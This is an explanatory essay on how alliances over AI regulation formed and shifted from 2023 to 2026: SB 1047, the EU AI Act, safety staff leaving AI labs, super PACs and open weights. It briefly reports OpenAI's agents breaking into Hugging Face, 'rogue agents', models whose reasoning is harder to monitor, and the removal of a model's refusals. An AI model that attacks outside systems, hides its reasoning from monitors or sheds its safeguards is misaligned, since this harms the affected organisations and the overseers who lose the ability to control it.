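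The senators' main complaint was that Meta seemed to have released LLaMA without seriously assessing the risk. In their example, a user asked for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused to write it, and LLaMA complied. The example showed that LLaMA lacked refusals, but a swindler can write such a note without help, so it was poor evidence of marginal risk. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own servers, and whether it thought some models were too capable to publish.

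The senators proposed no ban, but experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* feared for open-source AI because Congress was then deciding how to regulate the technology. Meta in effect answered the senators by releasing Llama 2 the following month.

Supporters of openness made a larger show of strength that autumn. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gathered signatures for its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in the week that President Biden issued an executive order on AI and Britain held its AI Safety Summit. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called that week an important moment in the debate. The joint statement concedes that people can abuse open models, but adds that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. More than 1,800 people signed it.

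The signatories included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, the head of Mistral, an investor from a16z and the French digital minister. Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini, all known for research on bias and other present harms, also signed, though they had little reason to trust Meta. The signatories all opposed the idea that only "tight and proprietary control" could keep people safe. The text does not address the harder question of which models a company should publish, and the signatories admit that they disagree about it. Like the statement on extinction, it attracted many signatories because it left out policy.

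The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched on 5 December 2023, was meant to last longer. It started with more than 50 members, including Hugging Face, Stability AI, Howard's fast.ai, NASA and many universities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among them. The members planned to build shared safety tests, support open models and advise policymakers.

Nvidia and Microsoft, which would lead the campaign for open weights in 2026, did not join the AI Alliance in 2023. AMD, Intel and Cerebras, the chipmakers that did join, were all trying to take business from Nvidia, and one of the alliance's aims was better software for a range of AI chips. So in 2023 openness appealed commercially to companies that were behind in chips or models.

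The AI Alliance did not settle what "open" meant. In *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, an IBM vice-president told Lazzaro (2023) that a working group would look into different degrees of openness. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the alliance would help "whether models are shared openly or not". Lazzaro wondered whether Meta was changing the ideals of open source to suit itself, since researchers had called its description of Llama 2 as open source "borderline dishonest".

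### Mistral, three governments and the EU AI Act

In Europe, the AI Act nearly failed because of a dispute over foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build applications. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for the companies that made these models. At a technical meeting on 9 November 2023, representatives of several governments opposed any such rules, and Parliament's negotiators walked out two hours early, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). France, Germany and Italy had changed their position under pressure from national AI companies. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha feared that strict rules would leave them behind American and Chinese competitors.

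The three governments then circulated a joint paper asking for codes of conduct, with no penalties at first (Euractiv, 2023). They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI because the risk lies in the application, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Howard had made much the same argument in July. Under the governments' plan, the law would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it (Fortune, 2023).

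Mistral had good access to the French government. Cédric O, one of its co-founders and a former digital minister, led its lobbying. He and the digital minister then in office had both signed Mozilla's statement. Aleph Alpha had funding from the German companies SAP and Bosch.

These companies wanted lighter rules for European developers, which is a different demand from open weights. The exemption would have applied to OpenAI's closed models as well as Mistral's open ones. It would also have left most of the legal burden on application developers, including small companies that built products on somebody else's model. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government in protest. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, dismissed the proposal as lofty principles that nobody would check or enforce.

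The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The deal that negotiators reached in December kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this top group. Developers who publish their weights under an open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless their model is in the top group. That exemption was much closer to what the open-weight camp had asked for than the three governments' plan was.

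### A truce among experts

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a paper on governing foundation models after convening experts with different views on openness. They found that the conflict between supporters and opponents of open models was receding. The NTIA's cautious report that month reflected the same mood.

But researchers who agree that some models are safe to publish and others may not be can still disagree about who decides and who pays if something goes wrong. California was already debating a bill that would settle both questions.

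### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, with the Center for AI Safety as one of its sponsors. The bill would have covered a model only if its training both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered any model made by spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model. The rules would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

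Developers of covered models would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training, and be able to shut the model down;
- assess the risks before release, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", and file a statement of compliance;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- let employees report safety problems without punishment.

Critical harms included the use of a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have set up a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

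The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August, Wiener weakened it by dropping a proposed new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty of perjury for false statements. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. He also limited the shutdown requirement after open-source developers complained that they couldn't switch off copies on other people's machines. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the senate approved the changes by 30 to 9 the next day.

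### Who took which side

| | Signed in 2023 | Position on SB 1047 | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elon Musk, xAI** | Pause letter | For | California should regulate AI as it would any product that could endanger the public. |
| **Geoffrey Hinton** | Extinction statement | For | The risks are real, and the bill balances them sensibly against the benefits. |
| **Yoshua Bengio** | Both | For | The bill is the least that effective regulation requires. |
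| **SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union** | – | For | The union wrote to the governor in support. It had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI copies of performers. |
| **Anthropic** | Extinction statement (Amodei) | Leaned for, after amendments | The benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but the company was not certain. |
| **OpenAI** | Extinction statement (Altman) | Against | The bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. The federal government should set the rules. |
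| **Meta** | Mozilla's statement (LeCun, Pineau) | Against | Developers would stop publishing models if they were liable for what others did with them. |
| **Andreessen Horowitz (a16z)** | Mozilla's statement (one investor) | Against | The bill would burden start-ups and open-source developers. |
| **Fei-Fei Li, Stanford** | – | Against | The bill would hurt open-source work and academic research. |
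| **Nancy Pelosi** | – | Against | The bill meant well but was ill informed, and California should protect small entrepreneurs and academics. |

Signing the extinction statement did not predict support for the bill. Altman and Amodei had both signed it and sold closed models, but they took opposite sides. Anthropic gave the bill guarded approval after asking for large changes and getting some of them. Microsoft also asked for changes. Musk, who had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, backed the bill without Anthropic's reservations. His company was not strictly a closed developer, since it had published the weights of its first Grok model in March.

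OpenAI could have complied with most of the bill fairly easily. It already tested its models before release, and because it kept their weights private, it could shut a model down. It argued mainly that the federal government, not the states, should make the rules. One national law would be simpler than 50 state laws, but Congress had not passed one and showed little sign of doing so. Leaving regulation to Congress therefore meant having no binding rules for the time being.

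Liability was a harder problem for open-weight developers. If someone used a covered model to attack a power grid, a closed developer could say that it had monitored customers and banned the attacker. If the attacker had instead removed an open model's refusals for $1,000, its developer would have to persuade a court that publishing the weights was consistent with reasonable care. The amendments solved the shutdown problem but not this one. LeCun suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, thought it would make open models safer and therefore more popular, because both harm and liability would become less likely.

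LeCun exaggerated the immediate effect. Meta's largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1, was trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. But the next generation would probably have crossed it, and a company planning a $100 million training run would want to know in advance whether it could publish the result. Li and Pelosi were right to worry about academics, though the effect on them would have been indirect. No university was going to spend $100 million on a model, but many relied on Meta's free models, which Meta might have stopped releasing.

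The companies were also divided internally. On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked the governor to sign the bill, and two former OpenAI researchers had campaigned for it under their own names. Democrats were split too. They controlled the legislature that passed the bill, but Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it. Critics said the bill would strengthen the largest AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI and Meta lobbying against it.

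Both sides had polls, but the wording of the questions made neither much use for judging informed opinion. In a survey for one of the bill's sponsors, 78 percent of American voters supported the bill after being told that companies would have to test for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. The California Chamber of Commerce found only 28 percent support in its own poll, after warning respondents that "small startup companies" might face fines of tens of millions of dollars without mentioning that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train.

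### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He argued that a smaller model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

This argument differed from OpenAI's argument for federal rules and Meta's argument about liability. Following it would lead to a law covering more companies, including the start-ups that a16z wanted to protect. The opponents didn't need to agree on an alternative, because all of them could accept having no bill. Wiener needed one text that Hinton, Anthropic, the actors' union and a majority of legislators would support, and every change that reassured one group risked losing another's support.

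The legislature had until 30 November to override the veto but did not. Newsom said he would work on new safeguards with outside experts, including Li's institute at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie had reported two months earlier that the conflict was receding.

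## What happens when safety staff leave

Two of the people who campaigned for SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year. People who worry about AI have been leaving the leading laboratories since 2020, and some of the alliances in this debate shifted soon after one of them left. A departure can affect the line-up in four ways:

- the person who leaves reveals something outsiders didn't know;
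- they give up money, which makes their warning easier to believe;
- they start or join an organisation that wants a different policy;
- the people who remain become more alike, because fewer of them disagree with the company.

A shift that follows a resignation may have other causes. The well-known cases are also a poor sample of departures. Many people who leave because they think their company is careless never criticise it in public, and others leave mainly because they disliked working there or expected to do better research elsewhere.

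### The founders of Anthropic

In December 2020 Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice-president of research. His sister Daniela, Jack Clark and several other senior colleagues left at about the same time, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* gives the usual explanation, that they wanted AI to be built more carefully. Amodei has denied that they left over OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He says that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people with a different one should carry it out.

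No policy alliance visibly changed in the following year. OpenAI already sold access to its models and kept the weights private, and Anthropic later did the same. The split began to matter only in August 2024, nearly four years after the founders left, when the two companies took opposite sides on SB 1047. By then Amodei had his own company and could take a position without Altman's agreement. Many pause campaigners think the founders made the danger worse by giving OpenAI another strong competitor.

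Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, in the same month that Amodei left OpenAI. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. A year later she founded DAIR, which in 2023 attacked the pause letter for exaggerating what AI could do. DAIR and Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded, later disagreed about whether extinction was worth discussing.

### The board that dismissed Altman

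A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business and had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among them and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

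Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of those five days, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, though many people saw the dispute as a fight between safety and profit. Toner later said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dispute was at least indirectly about safety, because directors can't supervise work they don't know about. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

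The outcome probably made OpenAI's leaders more alike, since two of the directors who had been willing to overrule Altman were gone. The employees' threat is weaker evidence that they agreed with him about safety, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him.

### Leike, Sutskever and the right to criticise

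Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned on 14 May 2024. They had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people. The company had promised this research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Leike said that his team had struggled to get enough, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks later, and in June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. Both men went on working at closed laboratories, so their departures strengthened OpenAI's competitors but not the pause camp.

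Days after they resigned, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had left in April without signing, believing this would cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Within about a week OpenAI said it would not take anyone's earned shares and began releasing former employees from the promise, so Kokotajlo kept his shares.

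This is one of the few cases where cause and effect are close enough to check. Outsiders hadn't known about the terms, former staff helped to expose them, and OpenAI dropped them almost immediately. The affair also reached Anthropic, which admitted in a statement quoted in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that it had put similar terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since 1 June, and said that nobody had ever risked losing earned shares for criticising it.

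On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to let staff report dangers anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. They said ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Four signatories still worked at OpenAI and withheld their names.

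The letter didn't mention a pause or the release of weights, so people could support it whatever they thought about either. That September, Toner and Saunders appeared before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Margaret Mitchell, one of the researchers who had attacked the pause letter the year before. Mitchell had lost her job at Google in 2021. The three had different fears about AI, but all knew how hard it was to oversee an AI company from inside. California later included whistleblower protections in SB 53.

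### Former staff against OpenAI

When OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders. They said they had joined the company to make powerful AI safe, and had left because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely and honestly. They also rejected OpenAI's argument that Congress should act instead. Their letter made it harder for OpenAI to speak for everyone who knew the technology, but the governor still vetoed the bill.

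In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including both men, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control over its business. The former employees said OpenAI's leaders had cited that control when recruiting them and had called it essential to the mission. Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047. Other former staff joined Geoffrey Hinton that month in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the non-profit's control.

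On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in charge, a decision it said it had made after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Official pressure is the more likely cause, because the attorneys general could obstruct the plan and the former employees couldn't. The former employees added evidence that only insiders could give about the promises OpenAI had made to its staff. The case also put them on the same side as Musk, who was building a competing laboratory, though that alliance didn't need to extend beyond the lawsuit.

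The departures also reduced the number of people inside OpenAI who might object to its plans. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the group working on the safety of future, much more powerful systems had shrunk from about 30 people to 16. He was counting from outside the company, and his figures don't show what the remaining staff believed. Some differences of opinion remained at OpenAI, since Altman said its researchers helped shape the employees' letter of July 2026.

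### Departures that changed little

In February 2026 several people resigned from AI companies within about a week. Their reasons had little in common, though *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) treated the resignations as one story. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic, had led its Safeguards Research Team and worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* (Landymore).

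Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only from AI. Briefly's summary of the same article quotes him as saying that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He left to pursue poetry. About two weeks later Anthropic became less willing to stop on its own, dropping its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Nothing except their order links the two events, and his letter gave campaigners no particular decision to oppose.

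Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in July over a Google deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Before leaving, he got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent the company's leaders a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Google replied that it still opposed those uses. Turner has since begun campaigning about a wider danger. He now says that OpenAI and Anthropic should both slow down on their own, and that the United States and China will have to coordinate.

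### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, trained new models and was not on a safety team. He had done this work for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. When he resigned, he said he had found Anthropic's efforts sincere. But he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

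In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the danger. People at Anthropic understood it, he wrote, but expected everyone else to behave irresponsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble. He was more hopeful about cooperation, because the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American laboratories more feasible.

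Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left without any, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. According to Zvi, in *AI #195*, he pledged in November to donate his equity. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics think such warnings are meant to raise the companies' valuations. Coxon's choice is a good answer to them because it shows that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right. He revealed little about Anthropic's conduct, since he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors.

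Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. According to The State of AI, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His statement is more informative than Coxon's because he stayed at the company, holds a senior post, and spoke when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, saw this open support from current staff as the difference from earlier resignations. It suggests that departures don't always quiet the remaining critics and leave a company more uniform.

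### Did he cause the calls for a slowdown?

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, four days after the resignation, and Altman and Musk soon agreed with him. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and that the executives' statements increased it further.

But Amodei had already warned about AI and asked for slower development. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had suspended some training in August. Four days is also a short time to write a three-step plan and commit a company to the first step, so Amodei had probably started earlier. In *The Curve Bends You*, Zvi attributes the change of mood to the Hugging Face attack, Coxon and the events around them together, which fits the record better than crediting any one of them.

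Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's earlier resignation post and about a million for Sharma's in its first two days, according to Fortune (2026). Sharma and Coxon left the same company seven months apart, and the attack on Hugging Face happened in between, which suggests that the attack made people more willing to listen. The comparison is rough, though, because Coxon also made a much plainer accusation, and Sharma hadn't given up shares in the same public way. Coxon may have affected when the executives spoke and how many people heard them, even if they would have said much the same without him.

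### The New York hearing

On 5 October Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, testified before the New York City Council. Coxon said people would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Kokotajlo asked the companies to be more open and to slow down. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked about competition with China, Turner answered that AI which doesn't share human goals "is everyone's adversary" and might one day be more powerful than China, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

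Meta had agreed to send someone, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, stayed away even after being subpoenaed, and CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the city began legal action.

Menin asked the companies to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that a chance of 1, 10 or 20 percent would be equally unacceptable. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), she added that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can control them. Applied strictly, that standard is a conditional pause. But Altman had just told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers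 Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

The council was considering ten bills, whose proposals included independent approval of AI systems used in the city, a "kill switch", and a share of any fines for whistleblowers. A city has limited power over companies that operate worldwide, so the hearing's main effect was probably to make company officials respond in public, under oath, to what former colleagues had been saying. Menin had credited whistleblowers with alerting the world to AI's dangers, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). That overstates their role, since the heads of three laboratories had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack on its systems.

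### Firings and another resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the start of October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants. That would be a shift from working on the company's voluntary disclosures towards supporting rules set from outside. OpenAI's November proposal still included no outside inspector, so there is little sign that he changed the company's position.

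OpenAI also fired several researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* says there were three, all working on safety, and that the company accused them of leaking details of experiments with looped transformers. These models pass their internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, which can make their reasoning harder to monitor. Alexander, who wrote the post, thinks the accusations were probably false. Dugan instead describes the alleged leak as information about rogue agents. When asked about the firings at the hearing, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and that OpenAI protects employees who report safety concerns.

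Staff who resign choose when to leave and what to say, whereas a firing gives the company those choices and may frighten others into silence. If Alexander is right about the accusations, the firings are a good argument for the protections that former staff requested in 2024.

### Should careful people quit?

Alexander's objection to unilateral stopping applies to individuals as well as companies. By the definition Zvi quotes, the view Alexander opposes covers even employees who work on making models safer, so careful companies could lose the staff his fallback plan relies on.

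The objection is strongest for safety researchers. If they all left, a laboratory could continue with fewer people able to notice or report a dangerous result. xAI has had few such researchers, and that didn't stop it from building larger models, even after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in 2025. The objection is much weaker for someone like Coxon, because his work made new models more capable. His departure slowed Anthropic somewhat but didn't reduce its safety team.

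People who favour quitting say that safety staff make a company look safer than it is. Managers can cite them to recruits and lawmakers, and their routine work may remove a model's embarrassing behaviour without fixing the cause, so customers buy a product that only looks safe. People who favour staying reply that the company would hire someone less scrupulous to do the same work. They also distrust any plan that lets conditions worsen in the hope that a public failure will prompt improvement. The strength of each argument depends on the job. The argument for quitting applies less to a researcher who makes dangerous behaviour easier to detect than to one who trains a model to hide it.

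In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different objection to staying. He prefers rules that would still work well if everybody followed them. Staff at each leading laboratory can tell themselves that they are the responsible ones and must be first, but if they all act on that belief, none will stop. This gives employees a good reason to doubt their own excuse, but it doesn't show that every company is equally careful.

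Some critics of the laboratories want staff to use their influence without necessarily resigning. A September 2025 post, read aloud on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2025), urges employees who would prefer a ban on human-level AI to say so publicly. Akash wants many of them to move into government policy work. Others could check the companies from outside, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin supports both objecting from inside and leaving loudly. He thinks companies respond because they fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people.

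Alexander proposes that employees organise. American law protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union, and top researchers are hard to replace. If OpenAI's managers wanted to build a model that is harder to monitor because they expected Anthropic to build one first, organised staff at both companies could refuse together, so neither would fall behind. Alexander accepts that the law might not protect a strike over a purely political demand, and that Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead. He also thinks staff should act soon, since AI could begin to replace them as early as 2027.

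Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company could stop training more capable models and move those staff to alignment or product work. If competitors didn't follow, it could resume. This answers much of Alexander's worry, because the company would keep its careful people and give them more time for safety. But an individual researcher can only ask for such a change or refuse to work on more capable models.

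The people who left don't agree on what others should do. Leike took his research to another frontier AI lab. Turner wants each company to slow down without waiting for the others. Coxon asked researchers whether they should stay quiet or use the moment to demand different conditions. Researchers who resign before making such demands have less bargaining power.

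## Alliances in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, less than four months after the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasoned step by step and came close to OpenAI's best in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek said the final training run of the model R1 was built on had used less than $6 million worth of computing. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, but investors panicked, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

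Until then, Americans had argued about open weights mainly in terms of misuse and corporate power, but now they also argued about whose models the rest of the world would build on. Amodei wrote within days that the United States should tighten limits on chip sales to China. Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and by April he had promised an open-weight model. Hausenloy (2025), a policy researcher who mapped the factions around President Trump that month, thought Altman was trying to beat DeepSeek in a way that might harm national security.

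Hausenloy considered the accelerationists the most powerful group, and counted a16z, Meta and Nvidia among them. The national-security hawks disagreed about whether to speed America up or hold China back. Holding China back could mean keeping weights, and even training methods, secret. DeepSeek's success therefore gave hawks reasons both to publish American models and to keep them closed. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July, encouraged American companies to release open models, partly because they could become the standard abroad.

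Hausenloy's third group, the populist right, distrusted the whole project but had little influence on official policy. Yet three weeks before the Action Plan came out, the populists had helped defeat a measure the accelerationists badly wanted, a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The clause set no federal standard to replace those laws. OpenAI had asked the White House in March to relieve companies of conflicting state rules, and a16z and Meta also preferred a single national policy.

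The clause drew unusually broad opposition. Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley attacked it from the right, and Democrats opposed it almost unanimously. Child-safety groups wanted states to keep the power to regulate chatbots. Musicians wanted to preserve a Tennessee law that restricts copying singers' voices. AI safety groups expected Congress not to replace the state laws, and Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt.

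Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first negotiated a five-year version of the clause with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate. She then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the clause. On 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

The senators were less united than that count indicates. Cruz himself voted for deletion once his side had clearly lost, and many senators in the majority still wanted a national law that would override the states. Like the opponents of SB 1047 a year earlier, the winners had to agree only on what they opposed.

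In November, the White House again looked for a way to stop state AI laws. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed David Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser. He said Sacks represented Big Tech, whose interests conflicted with those of Trump's voters. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, cites a poll in which only 17 percent of Americans wanted to see more AI in everyday life. Republican leaders failed to add preemption of state AI laws to that year's defence bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply with California's.

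### Left and right against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as they had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also signed the 2023 statement, but they did not sign this one because the ban would have stopped their companies from developing superintelligence.

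The institute gained supporters from outside the industry instead. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed its statement alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The statement did not specify who would enforce a ban or whether China had to accept it first. Bannon and Sanders later disagreed about China's part in any restrictions.

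Five months later, about 40 organisations formed a similar alliance by endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose stated purpose is to keep humans in charge of AI. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions), the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Toscano's institute. PauseAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that had supported SB 1047, also endorsed it.

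This list may be more useful politically than the October one, because a union or a church network can keep lobbying after a celebrity has lost interest. But the endorsers want different laws. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, while the Alliance for Secure AI declined to support the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026.

### Two funds and a primary in New York

The companies and their owners also organised, with much more money. Leading the Future, the fund that Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman backed, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One affiliate supports Democrats and another Republicans. A third, non-profit arm can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking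 for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

The fund wanted a single, light national framework to replace state laws. Trump wanted the same, but his advisers were angry that the fund had hired Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, someone described as familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face". The fund continued to support candidates from both parties.

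Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up an opposing network, Public First, to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Meta meanwhile started its own fund, partly to fight state rules, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Anthropic initially gave the Public First network $20 million. By late September 2026 the network's main committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

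OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were independent of the funds, but the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. The funds divided the industry over who should regulate AI and how strictly. Who may hold a model's weights is a separate question, so Andreessen and Brockman could finance the same candidates.

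Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. He had written New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The attack helped him at first, because he was little known and it made him famous as the man the AI industry feared. He lost in June, after Leading the Future had eventually spent about $8 million against him and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him.

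Voters in many other races could hardly have known that AI policy was at stake, because the advertisements praised candidates for defending jobs or supporting Trump and often didn't mention AI. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a committee linked to Leading the Future spent $877,000 helping his opponent. Such a defeat may frighten other politicians, but it is weak evidence of what voters wanted done about AI.

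### July 2026: two letters in five days

By July 2026 the White House had cut off access to Anthropic's strongest models for weeks, Kimi K3 had brought Chinese open weights close to the frontier, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was talking about sanctions on companies that distil American models. On 23 July nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House not to restrict open weights. The open-weights letter appeared the next day with 25 signatories, and Huang promoted it in his first post on X.

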